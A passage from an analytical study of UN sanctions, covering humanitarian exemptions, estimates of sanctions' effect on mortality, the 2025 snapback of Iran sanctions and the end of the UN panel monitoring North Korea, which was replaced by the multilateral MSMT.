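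Aid agencies also lost their banking channel into North Korea. In August 2017 the Council blacklisted the country's Foreign Trade Bank, but expressly allowed UN relief agencies to keep using it. A Russian bank that had been transferring the agencies' funds stopped within weeks, and they never found a lasting replacement. Staff had to bring in cash to pay for fuel, rent and local services. The exemption was clear, but it could not oblige any bank to handle the transfers.

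North Korea's government then did more to stop relief than the committee had. It closed the border in January 2020, and the last foreign UN staff left in March 2021. Opponents of the sanctions also used civilian hardship to argue for easing them. In December 2019 China and Russia circulated a draft resolution that would have lifted the bans on North Korean seafood and textile exports, partly to protect ordinary people's livelihoods. This would have benefited workers in those industries and also the state, which controls the export companies and takes much of their earnings.

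### A standing exemption for relief work

Case-by-case permission is slow partly because an asset freeze makes small payments illegal. If a blacklisted official runs a port, an aid agency that pays the port's fees may be breaking the law. The Council adopted Resolution 2664 in December 2022, with 14 votes in favour and India abstaining. The resolution removed this problem from all UN asset freezes. UN agencies, the Red Cross, non-governmental organisations in UN relief plans and their partners may now make payments and supply goods for humanitarian work without applying for permission first. They must make reasonable efforts to keep the benefits from blacklisted people.

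India feared that armed groups would pose as charities. The Council shared this concern and limited the exemption to two years for the sanctions on al-Qaida and Islamic State, but removed the limit in December 2024. Some diversion is likely wherever an armed group or a government taxes aid, and under a standing exemption the Council learns of it afterwards, if at all. But the amounts that could be diverted are much smaller than in Iraq, because agencies spend donors' money and the target has no oil revenue to steer towards friendly suppliers.

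The resolution probably helps coalitions hold together, since it addresses one common complaint without relaxing the measures aimed at weapons. But it addresses only part of the problem in Iran and North Korea. It applies to asset freezes but not to the ban on machinery for North Korea, so a water pump still needs the committee's approval. It does not bind the United States or the European Union in their own sanctions, although both have adopted similar exemptions. It also does not cover an Iranian importer who buys cancer drugs to sell to pharmacies. A bank may still refuse a relief agency's payment.

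### Estimates of deaths across many countries

Rodríguez and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Global Health*, estimated the effect of sanctions on mortality across 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. They compared each country's death rates in years with and without sanctions, adjusting for income, schooling, war and worldwide trends. Countries under sanctions are often in trouble already, so the researchers gave extra weight to the unsanctioned observations that most resembled the sanctioned ones. Death rates did not diverge before sanctions began, and they rose further the longer sanctions lasted. Infant mortality was about 6 percent higher in the first three years of economic sanctions and about 10 percent higher after more than six years.

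A further test uses votes in the UN General Assembly. The United States and the European Union are more likely to sanction governments that vote differently from them, and voting differently should not by itself raise mortality. The study uses these voting differences to predict sanctions, then tests whether the predicted sanctions are associated with higher mortality, which they are for infants. The test would be misleading if governments that vote against the West also ran their economies worse. Most of the study's main results hold after controlling for trade and economic policies, but these are only rough measures of how well a government manages its economy.

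From these results, the study estimates that unilateral sanctions caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95 percent confidence interval 367,838 to 760,677), about five times the number of battle-related deaths. It found no significant effect of UN sanctions in any age group. The study counts American or European sanctions as "unilateral" only when the target country is not also under UN sanctions. Iraq in the 1990s, North Korea since 2006 and Iran before the 2015 deal belong mainly to the UN group, so the estimate for unilateral sanctions mostly does not cover them.

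The study's results do not rule out a sizeable effect of UN sanctions either. Earlier work by Gutmann and colleagues, which Majdzadeh cites, found that UN sanctions reduced life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years on average. Iran's record shows no such drop, but a single country's record cannot disprove an average effect.

The total also depends on treating sanctions as either present or absent, regardless of severity. The study reports that its estimate equals 3.6 percent of all deaths in sanctioned countries, which implies that about 15.7 million people die there each year from all causes, more than a quarter of the world's total. Iran, Syria, Cuba and Venezuela together account for roughly a million of those deaths. Much of the estimated toll must therefore come from applying an average effect to populous countries under lighter sanctions. The claim that sanctions raise mortality in some countries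 is more credible than the global estimate.

Economists have also challenged related work on Venezuela by two of the authors. A 2019 paper by Weisbrot and Jeffrey Sachs attributed more than 40,000 deaths there to American sanctions, but *Revisiting the evidence*, a Brookings Institution paper, found that its method could not establish causation. In 2026 Santos, Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles argued that most of Venezuela's economic decline came before the sanctions. *The Role of Sanctions in Venezuela's Collapse* replies that this is false, and that their conclusion would in any case require ignoring the oil price. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, published that reply and funded the *Lancet Global Health* study. The study's lead author declares that he is an expert witness in litigation involving Venezuela. These interests are a reason to want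 researchers with no stake in the argument to replicate the estimates, though they do not make the estimates wrong.

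## How UN sanctions on Iran returned without Russia and China

Russia and China voted for all six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme that the Security Council adopted between 2006 and 2010. In September 2025, Britain, France and Germany brought those resolutions back into force through snapback, a procedure that needed neither Russian nor Chinese consent. Russia and China denied that the resolutions were back in force.

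### What Russia and China got for their votes

The IAEA's governing board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, with Russia and China voting in favour. Both had business in Iran to protect. Russia was building a nuclear power station at Bushehr and selling Iran arms, while China bought Iranian oil and wanted to develop Iranian oil and gas fields. Neither vetoed sanctions, but both used the threat of a veto to keep their own trade exempt.

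Resolution 1737, which imposed the first sanctions in December 2006, exempted equipment and fuel for reactors like the one at Bushehr. Resolution 1929 of June 2010 was the harshest of the six, but it did not limit Iran's oil sales. Its arms ban followed the categories of a UN arms register that largely leaves out surface-to-air missiles, so it did not clearly cover the S-300 air-defence system that Russia had agreed to sell. Russia chose to cancel the delivery a few months later.

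The United States also made concessions outside the Council. Less than three weeks before the 2010 vote, it lifted American sanctions on Russia's state arms exporter and three other Russian entities. American officials denied that this was a trade for Russia's vote, but the timing suggests that it at least helped. American officials also encouraged Gulf producers to assure China that it could replace any oil it lost from Iran.

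In the repeated game, these concessions kept the cost of enforcement c low for the two states most likely to leave. They also left the UN sanctions too narrow to do Iran much economic damage. The United States and the European Union did most of the damage with their own measures against Iranian banks and oil. Support among the Council's elected members was slipping. The vote on resolution 1737 was unanimous, but Brazil and Turkey voted against resolution 1929 and Lebanon abstained.

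### The 2015 deal

On 14 July 2015, Iran, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran agreed to cut its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by two thirds and to give up 98 percent of its enriched uranium. According to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), the American ambassador, Samantha Power, said Iran had enough enriched uranium for ten nuclear weapons and would be left with a fraction of the amount needed for one. In return, the other parties would end their nuclear-related sanctions. The United States kept its sanctions over terrorism and human rights.

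The old resolutions had demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. The deal let it enrich a limited amount under inspection, but it would lose the sanctions relief if it cheated. Iran declared that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its side of the deal.

Lifting the sanctions created a problem for the Western governments, because once the Council had ended the old resolutions, Russia or China could veto any new resolution to restore the sanctions. Council members had split over much the same problem in 1999, when they considered rival drafts on Iraq.

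### How snapback works

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal, allows any state taking part in the deal to notify the Council of an issue that it believes amounts to "significant non-performance" by another participant. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would continue the relief. If no member has submitted a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so. Unless the Council adopts a draft, the six old resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. The state that gave notice can stop the process before then by reporting that the issue is resolved.

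Russia can veto a draft to impose sanctions, but under snapback the Council votes on a draft to continue sanctions relief, so a veto brings the sanctions back. If Britain alone voted against the draft, it would fail and sanctions would return, even if the other fourteen members, including Russia and China, voted for it. JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*, a news report, describes keeping Russia and China from blocking the return of sanctions as the purpose of the clause. Snapback went further than the reverse veto because it let a permanent member revive sanctions that the Council had already ended.

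Russia and China accepted this power in a unanimous vote, probably because it had limits. It would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, when the Council would also close its file on Iran's nuclear programme. Returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts already signed with Iran, provided the activities under them were consistent with both the old resolutions and the new one. This condition meant the protection did little for a company whose contract the old resolutions would have banned.

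The deal also had its own procedure for disputes. A complaint went first to a Joint Commission of the participants, which had 15 days to settle it. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both could then take another 15 days, and the commission had five more days to consider the result, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The whole process could take 35 days if the ministers and the board worked at the same time. If the issue was still unresolved, the complaining state could notify the Council. One of the main questions in 2025 was whether a state had to go through these steps before notifying the Council.

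### The American withdrawal and the attempt of 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. By Martin's reasoning, this damaged American credibility, because the United States had taken the deal to the Security Council only three years earlier. America's European allies, Russia and China all wanted to keep the deal.

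Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them in stages. According to a timeline in Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, Britain, France and Germany opened the deal's dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, but by 4 February the participants had extended the talks indefinitely. The Europeans evidently did not want to take the dispute to the Security Council quickly.

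A UN ban on arms sales to Iran was due to end in October 2020, and the Trump administration proposed extending it that August. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States. Russia and China voted against, and the other eleven Security Council members abstained. Six days later, the United States gave notice of snapback.

The United States argued that it was still a participant in the deal because Resolution 2231 names it among the "JCPOA participants" and includes no procedure for removing a state from that list. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, including Britain and France, rejected this, arguing that a country that had left the deal was no longer taking part in it. Indonesia, which held the Council's presidency, declined to act on the US notice, as did Niger, which held the presidency the following month. When the 30 days were up, the United States announced that the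 sanctions were back. The UN Secretary-General took no steps to restore them, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

The automatic rule still relied on people to carry it out. The Security Council's president had to accept the notice, UN staff had to revive the old sanctions lists, and governments had to tell their banks and customs officers that the law had changed. In 2020 hardly any of them would do so for the United States, because it had left the deal.

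### Notice, vote and return in 2025

By the summer of 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, far above the deal's limit of 3.67 percent and close to the 90 percent used in weapons. Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June, and the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors. Snapback would expire in October, when Russia was to preside over the Council. Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August, which allowed the full 30 days to run before Russia took over.

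Britain, France and Germany offered to postpone the deadline if Iran let inspectors work again, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections. Russia told the Security Council that Iran was making serious progress on meeting the European conditions. France replied that Iran had refused to take concrete steps and was still not open about where the uranium was.

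| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave notice | The United States, two years after leaving the deal | Britain, France and Germany, still in the deal |
| Draft to continue relief | The presidents declined to submit one | South Korea, as president, submitted one on 8 September |
| Vote | None | 4 for, 9 against, 2 abstentions on 19 September |
| After 30 days | The United States declared sanctions restored; the UN did not act | The UN treated sanctions as restored; Russia, China and Iran did not |

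The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief. South Korea abstained on the draft it had submitted. With only four votes in favour, the draft would have failed even if no member had a veto. Snapback would have let one government override the other fourteen, but nine of the fifteen members voted against relief. Those nine votes would have been just enough to pass new sanctions in the ordinary way, but Russia or China could have vetoed them.

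A week later, Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months to allow time for talks, but lost by the same count. The old resolutions took effect again at midnight GMT, the evening of 27 September in New York. The European Union restored its own sanctions two days later. Russia maintained that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback".

### Was the notice valid?

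The European case rests on the wording of resolution 2231. Britain's representative said that the procedure requires only a notice from a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance. The Europeans gave that notice, 30 days passed, and the Council did not adopt a resolution to continue sanctions relief. Resolution 2231 also provides that it will not expire in October 2025 if the old sanctions have already returned.

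Russia and China have two main objections. The first is that the Europeans lost the right to complain by breaking the deal themselves. In March 2026 Russia's representative said they had "stripped themselves of the right" through "chronic violations", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. After the American withdrawal, Iran received little of the trade it had expected, and in October 2023 the Europeans kept sanctions they were due to lift under the deal. France says it never violated the deal. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, made the same argument against the United States in 2020, citing a 1971 opinion of the International Court of Justice that a party which does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights that go with them.

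The other objection is about procedure. China's deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, told the General Assembly that the three governments had not used all the deal's means of settling disputes, according to Tabnak, an Iranian news site. Russia and China conclude from these objections that the notice had no effect, that resolution 2231 expired on schedule, and that Iran's nuclear programme is no longer on the Council's agenda.

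If the notice was valid, the argument from expiry fails, because the resolution expressly covers that case. The resolution's text favours the Europeans on validity. It does not require the complaining state to have met its own commitments, and it only "encourages" participants to use the deal's dispute procedure. But paragraph 37 of the deal calls for a notice to describe good-faith efforts to exhaust that procedure. The Europeans can point to the dispute they opened in 2020 and the years of talks that followed, though it is debatable whether a procedure extended indefinitely counts as exhausted.

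The objection that European states breached the deal has less support in the text, but it is awkward for Britain and France. In 2020 they refused to apply the list of participants literally when doing so would have helped the United States. They argue that the United States had announced its departure, whereas they had stayed in the deal, and this seems a real difference. But no court has ruled on any of this.

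The Council has dealt with the dispute only indirectly, when voting on whether to discuss Iran. These votes are procedural, so no member can veto them and nine votes are enough to put an item on the agenda. In March 2026, eleven members voted in favor, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The count was the same in June. A majority could therefore hold meetings about the restored sanctions, but it could not make the committee in charge of them work.

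### A committee without a chair and a panel without experts

The Council agrees on the chairs of all its committees together, at the start of each year. Russia and China would not accept a chair for an Iran committee that in their view did not exist. This held up the chairs of all the other committees and obstructed those handling sanctions on other countries. By July 2026 the Council had gone longer without committee chairs than at any time since its records of these appointments began in 1979, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Pakistan had suggested dealing with the Iran committee separately. In August the ten elected members and the five countries due to join them protested jointly, according to Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

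The committee had no chair, so the United States in March and Colombia in June tried to fill in while they held the Council presidency. Each drafted the report that the committee owes the Council every 90 days, and Russia and China blocked both. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) describes the June draft, which recorded 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze and no objections from the committee. Russia and China had answered each request with a note that they did not recognise the committee, but this did not stop the exemptions. They also opposed the appointment of eight experts to the panel and an American proposal to update the list of sanctioned people and companies, and neither went ahead.

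Russia and China may have regarded the exemptions as meaningless, but requests to release money still went through, while measures that would have tightened the sanctions did not. Without updates, the restored list also misses any front company Iran has set up since the 2015 deal.

The panel was also vulnerable because its mandate needed renewal. Resolution 1929 had created it for one year, and snapback restored the old resolutions as they stood, so the sanctions and the committee came back without an end date but the panel's mandate would run out on 26 September 2026. The United States proposed extending it for another year, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal on 17 September despite 11 votes in favour. Somalia, which had voted against prolonging Iran's sanctions relief a year earlier, abstained.

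By then the panel had existed for almost a year without any members. Russia and China had rejected the candidates in the spring, which left the panel unable to work, and the veto made that permanent. Behnam Ben Taleblu, an analyst at a Washington institute that favours pressure on Iran, had told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge snapback by whether the Americans and Europeans could recreate the panel, and by that test it failed.

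Russia had a direct interest in the outcome. American ambassador Mike Waltz said that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, and another American statement, reported by VOA, added attack helicopters in January 2026. The restored sanctions forbid such sales. Both claims come from the United States, a party to the dispute, and an independent panel would have been the obvious body to check them.

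Russia and China did not block every Council action against Iran. War began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran and Iran struck back at Gulf states hosting American bases. According to Security Council Report, the Council condemned the Iranian strikes on 11 March in resolution 2817, and Russia and China abstained although either could have vetoed it. The Gulf states had proposed the resolution and 135 countries co-sponsored it, so a veto would have offended many more governments than the veto of the panel did.

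In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. Russia and China, which had supported the 2006 report, voted against this one. When the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, briefed the Council on 27 October, Russia and China again tried to keep the subject off the agenda and lost 11 to 2, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Grossi said Iran had still not given his inspectors what they needed to verify the 440 kilograms of enriched uranium. The United States has proposed a monitoring panel outside the UN but has not explained how it would work. AP mentions as a possible model the team that several governments formed after the North Korea panel ended.

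### What an automatic rule can restore

Snapback restored a legal ban and every UN member's duty to apply it, so a government willing to enforce the sanctions could act without waiting for the Council to agree. But each later step needed a new Council decision, which Russia and China could block.

Better drafting might have removed some of the obstacles. Resolution 2231 could have kept the panel in place as long as the sanctions lasted, let the Secretary-General appoint its members, and made the Council's president the committee's chair whenever members failed to agree on one. In 2015, when they expected the deal to work, Russia and China gave up their veto over the return of sanctions, and they might have accepted these provisions too.

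No wording of the snapback provision could have made Russia and China enforce the sanctions. Before each vote between 2006 and 2010, the two countries had negotiated protections for their trade and helped shape the demands on Iran. In 2025 the sanctions returned without any such negotiation, while Russia was using Iranian-designed drones in Ukraine and China was buying most of Iran's oil. Snapback did not reduce what either country would lose by enforcing the sanctions or give either one more reason to enforce them.

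Threatening snapback may have achieved more than using it. Iran signed the Cairo agreement with the IAEA twelve days after the European notice. The agreement lapsed after the sanctions returned, and Grossi was still calling for its revival in October 2026. The Europeans cannot make the same threat again, because the procedure in resolution 2231 could be used only once. The reverse veto now protects the restored sanctions. If the United States, Britain and France ever agreed to end them, Russia and China would have to decide whether to vote to repeal measures that, in their view, ended in 2025.

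## How UN monitoring of North Korea ended

Russia ended the UN panel on North Korea in March 2024, after the panel had worked for 15 years and published 20 reports. By then the panel was investigating Russia's own purchases of North Korean arms. That October, 11 governments set up a substitute outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which neither Russia nor China has joined.

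### Ten unanimous votes

The Security Council unanimously adopted ten sanctions resolutions between October 2006 and December 2017, following North Korea's six nuclear tests and, according to MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), its launch of more than 120 ballistic missiles. The early resolutions dealt mainly with weapons, the goods needed to make them, and luxuries for the elite. In 2016 the Council began to cut the country's ordinary income.

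| Resolution | Occasion | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2270, March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test | Ban on coal and iron exports, except for "livelihood purposes"; foreign banks must close the accounts they hold for North Korean banks |
| 2321, November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | Yearly limit on coal exports of about $400 million or 7.5 million tonnes, whichever is lower |
| 2371, August 2017 | Two long-range missile tests | Full ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
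| 2375, September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports; limit on refined fuel imports of 2 million barrels a year; no new work permits for North Koreans abroad |
| 2397, December 2017 | Another long-range missile test | Refined fuel limit cut to 500,000 barrels; crude oil limit of 4 million; workers abroad must go home within two years |

China accounted for roughly nine-tenths of North Korea's trade, so these measures mostly restricted Chinese firms, but China's leaders had reasons to accept them. After North Korea's fourth nuclear test, South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system whose radar could see into China. North Korea conducted its sixth test on the day President Xi Jinping was opening a summit in Xiamen. By then the United States was threatening to use force and had begun to penalise Chinese banks, and China's leaders probably thought that voting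 for sanctions would harm China less than either.

China limited sanctions that might have brought down the North Korean government. A collapse could have sent refugees, and perhaps American troops, to China's border. The March 2016 sanctions on coal had a "livelihood" exception so loose that China's imports of North Korean coal rose that year. In September 2017 the first American draft resolution proposed a full oil embargo and an asset freeze on North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, but the adopted text contained neither. The later limit on crude oil was close to common estimates of what China was already sending.

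### Looser borders and the veto of 2022

The danger of war receded in 2018. Kim announced a pause in nuclear and long-range missile tests, met Xi three times by the end of June, and met President Trump in Singapore. In July, Russia and China delayed an American request that the sanctions committee declare that North Korea had exceeded that year's limit on refined fuel. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported that North Koreans were back at work in north-eastern China and that business in the border towns had picked up.

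But China's recorded imports from North Korea fell by almost 90% in 2018, so its customs officers were evidently still turning away declared coal and textiles. Enforcement seems to have weakened mostly on labour, smuggling and fuel, which are largely absent from trade figures.

In December 2019, China and Russia circulated a draft resolution to ease sanctions on North Korean seafood, textiles and labour. It would have cancelled the order to send North Korean workers home, days before the 22 December deadline. The two countries never put it to a vote, presumably because the United States would have vetoed it.

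North Korea resumed long-range missile tests in 2022. In Resolution 2397, the Council had said that it "will take action" to restrict fuel supplies further after another such launch. The United States proposed lowering the crude oil limit to 3 million barrels and the refined fuel limit to 375,000. Thirteen members voted for the draft on 26 May, but China and Russia vetoed it. The vote was the first serious split among the permanent members over a North Korea sanctions resolution, according to FOX 29's *China and Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea* (2022).

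Xinhua's *UN Security Council fails to adopt resolution on DPRK sanctions* (2022) reported that China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, argued that the resolutions were "an integral whole" and that governments should not emphasise the sanctions alone. He had some grounds for this, since the resolutions also call for talks, and Resolution 2397 mentions suspending or lifting sanctions if North Korea complies. North Korea had stopped its long-range tests for four years without the Council easing any sanctions in return. But the pause was much less than the disarmament the Council had demanded, and it had ended by May 2022. China had voted in 2017 to tighten fuel limits if North Korea conducted another long-range test, but it vetoed the tighter limits after North Korea did so.

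The veto led to a debate in the General Assembly under a rule only a month old. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Yesterday's Vote on a Sanctions Resolution* (2022) gives 8 June as the expected date. The Assembly could make China and Russia explain the veto but could not reverse it.

### The end of the panel

The 2022 veto blocked new sanctions but did not affect monitoring. The panel's eight experts, including one from Russia and one from China, kept writing two reports a year, and the Council renewed their mandate each March. Russia voted for the renewal in 2023.

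A year later the Council postponed the vote from 22 to 28 March to allow more negotiation, but the text it voted on was unchanged, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, called the sanctions "detached from reality", the Associated Press (2024) reported. He also accused the panel of "playing along with Western approaches", according to Xinhua's *Russia vetoes UNSC draft resolution on DPRK* (2024).

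Nebenzia wanted the sanctions themselves to expire each year unless the Council renewed them. This would have removed the reverse veto and let Russia end the sanctions on its own by vetoing their renewal. The United States was never likely to accept that in exchange for another year of monitoring.

Nebenzia was right that sanctions had not stopped North Korea's nuclear programme, but this was equally true in March 2023, when Russia supported the panel. The difference was that North Korea had begun supplying Russia with ammunition in September 2023. The veto came weeks after the panel said it was looking into the transfers (Bottollier-Depois, 2024, *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N.Korea sanctions*). This timing strongly supports the view of the United States, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain, whose joint statement called the veto "an attempt to silence independent, objective investigations"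 (Permanent Mission of Japan to the United Nations, 2024).

China's motives are less clear. The panel had often reported on Chinese companies and ships, and China's abstention let Russia take the blame for ending the panel.

In April, days before their mandate expired, three of the experts went to Ukraine to examine a missile that had struck Kharkiv in January. They identified it as North Korean, which meant that Russia, a permanent member of the Council, had broken an arms embargo it had voted for.

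### What Russia was buying

Before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia gave up little by enforcing the North Korea sanctions. By late 2023 it was short of shells, and enforcement would have meant doing without North Korea's. In the repeated game, its cost of enforcement c had risen sharply. The security benefit s had probably fallen, since North Korea was arming Russia against a country that Russia's Western rivals supported. Russia and North Korea signed a partnership treaty in June 2024, and North Korean troops began arriving in Russia that autumn.

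MSMT's first report, published in May 2025, covers January 2024 to April 2025. It usually marks where a figure comes from:

| Finding | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery and rocket ammunition shipped to Russia in 2024 | Up to 9 million rounds | A participating government |
| 122 mm and 152 mm ammunition shipped, August 2023 to March 2025 | 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds | Open Source Centre, a research group that uses public data |
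| Ballistic missiles sent to Russia in 2024 | At least 100 | A participating government |
| Heavy guns, rocket launchers and other vehicles | More than 200 | A participating government |
| Troops sent in late 2024 | Over 11,000 | A participating government |
| More troops, January to March 2025 | Over 3,000 | A participating government |
| Visas sought for workers in Russia in 2024 | 8,000 | A participating government |

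The team does not name the governments, so outsiders cannot check most of the large numbers. The two ammunition estimates also differ widely. The government's figure of nine million rounds between January and mid-December 2024 averages about 780,000 a month, while the Open Source Centre's range averages 210,000 to 290,000. The Centre counted fewer types of ammunition and the government's figure is a maximum, which explains some of the gap but perhaps not all of it.

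The evidence that the trade took place is much stronger than the evidence for how much was traded. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined missile wreckage in Ukraine and found Korean lettering and parts that matched North Korean designs. One component carried the number 113, possibly the year 2024 in North Korea's calendar, so the missile may have been only months old when Russia fired it. North Korea and Russia acknowledged the troop deployment in April 2025.

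Russia gave North Korea military help in return. According to participating governments, it sent at least one Pantsir, a mobile air-defence vehicle, and shared data from missile strikes, which improved the missiles' guidance. It also supplied more refined fuel than the UN limit allows. Russia was therefore breaking the sanctions and helping the missile programme they were meant to stop.

### Eleven governments in place of a panel

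*Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024) reports that the United States began looking for an alternative as soon as the panel lost its mandate. The members of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. Their representatives first met as a steering committee in Washington in February 2025.

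The team combines information from its members with public sources. For its second report, on hacking and remote computer work, it also used information from companies, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on the Report Covering DPRK Cyber and IT Worker Activities* (2025). Before publishing its third report, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), it notified 35 countries, and it printed the replies that contained substantial new information. The team says it cannot independently verify every media report it uses, but it expresses "high confidence" in its findings.

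*The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring*, an assessment published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, describes gains and losses from moving the monitoring outside the UN. Russia and China can no longer keep findings about their own companies out of the reports. But the Russian and Chinese experts used to challenge their colleagues' evidence, which made whatever the panel agreed on harder to dismiss. The eleven governments all favour the sanctions, so none has much reason to challenge the evidence in that way.

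The assessment also predicted that neutral governments would tend to ignore the team, because it has no UN authority and cooperating with it might look like siding with the West. Responses so far have been better than predicted. Greig (2026), in *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*, writes that after the report on computer workers, Argentina froze assets in a money-laundering investigation and Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger of identity documents. Laos replied that 19 of the North Koreans named had left by 2025, but denied that several of the listed companies existed.

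These governments had their own reasons to act, since forgery and money laundering are ordinary crimes. China also appears to have acted for its own reasons. Greig reports that Chinese authorities tightened surveillance of North Korean computer workers after several spying cases, including an arrest in April 2025 over stolen military secrets. One North Korean company had to lease a building just across the border, where its staff could still use the Chinese internet.

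### Workers abroad and the October sanctions

The labour report of 16 September 2026 estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans are working in at least 17 countries, almost seven years after the deadline for sending them home. China has 20,000 to 70,000 of them and Russia 15,000 to 30,000, which leaves only about 600 to 1,300 in the other countries, which include Cambodia, Mongolia, Nigeria and Tanzania. Even perfect enforcement in those countries would therefore reduce the total very little.

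China sent home between 10,000 and 20,000 North Korean workers from 2023 to 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived in the year to January 2026. Russia admits some workers on student visas, and others build military drones at Alabuga in Tatarstan.

The team puts the programme's earnings in 2025 at $450 million to $800 million, of which the North Korean state takes 80 to 90 percent. At the reported average of $7,500 a year, 30,000 workers in Russia would earn $225 million. To reach $800 million, the other 71,000 workers would have to earn about $8,000 each, more than those in Russia, even though monthly wages in Russia can be up to five times those in China, according to the report. Computer workers, who can earn up to $10,000 a month, may account for the difference, but then the total depends largely on how many of them there are.

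In its last report, the UN panel had counted more than 100,000 workers in about 40 countries. The team counted fewer countries, perhaps because workers had left some of them, or perhaps only because it applied a stricter standard of evidence.

Three rounds of sanctions followed in October. On 12 October the EU listed three people and four organisations, including Samolet, a Russian property developer which the EU accused of employing North Koreans on building sites in Vladivostok, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets alleged North Korea-Russia arms trade in expanded sanctions crackdown*. Ten European countries outside the EU, including Serbia, aligned themselves with the listings. On 23 October Australia sanctioned two people and two companies, all already under American sanctions, according to iTnews' *Australia sanctions North Korean IT worker bosses and financiers*.

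On 28 October the United States sanctioned ten people and a North Korean-run centre in Russia. The sums in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US Sanctions Facilitators Of North Korean IT Worker Schemes Targeting Businesses* (2026), a law firm's summary, total about $8 million, some of it over more than a year. That is at most 2 percent of one year's estimated labour income. The member governments said the October measures built on the team's reports, according to Anews' *EU, US, allies urges North Korea to abandon nuclear, missile programs* (2026).

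38 North had warned that members might go easy on China to protect their trade. The labour report does not support this, since it places most of the workers in China. The sanctions fit the warning better. Several of the listed North Koreans and North Korean companies operate from China, but press accounts of the three rounds name no Chinese citizens or companies. The lists include several Russian citizens and businesses, though fewer of the workers are in Russia.

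North Korea called the team a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*). Its foreign ministry maintained that sending workers abroad was a legitimate right under its treaties with other countries (The Korea Times, *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'*). This argument is weak because Article 103 of the UN Charter puts members' Charter obligations above their other treaties. The team has no UN mandate, but the ban on workers comes from Security Council resolutions that Russia and China voted for.

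After the October sanctions, the ministry accused the West of a "strategic failure" and said sanctions would never work, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). This is harder to answer because North Korea launched about 150 ballistic missiles between 2019 and April 2025, more than in the eleven years when the Council was adopting its sanctions.

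The team's governments urged the Council, with both the second and third reports, to restore the UN panel, which would need Russia's consent. The team, their substitute for the panel, depends a good deal on the United States. President Trump has been eager to restart talks with North Korea and has repeatedly called it a "nuclear power", according to Reuters' *US sanctions North Korean network accused of defrauding businesses*. He kept American sanctions in place throughout his earlier summits with Kim, and the October listings suggest that he has not yet decided to trade them away.

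## Sanctions-busting trading states and shadow shipping

Russia and China used their votes and vetoes in the Security Council to protect their trade with Iran and North Korea. The United Arab Emirates has no veto, but for decades its traders sold Iran much of what American sanctions were meant to keep out. Researchers call trade or aid from third states that replaces what sanctions cut off "sanctions busting", and a surprising amount of it comes from allies of the enforcing state.

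### Profit and patronage

*Busted Sanctions* (Early, 2015) divides sanctions busters into states that trade with the target for profit and states that give it aid for political reasons. A target that has lost its usual suppliers and customers pays more for imports and accepts less for exports. The higher profit margins attract private firms, whose government only has to leave them alone and fend off complaints from the enforcing state.

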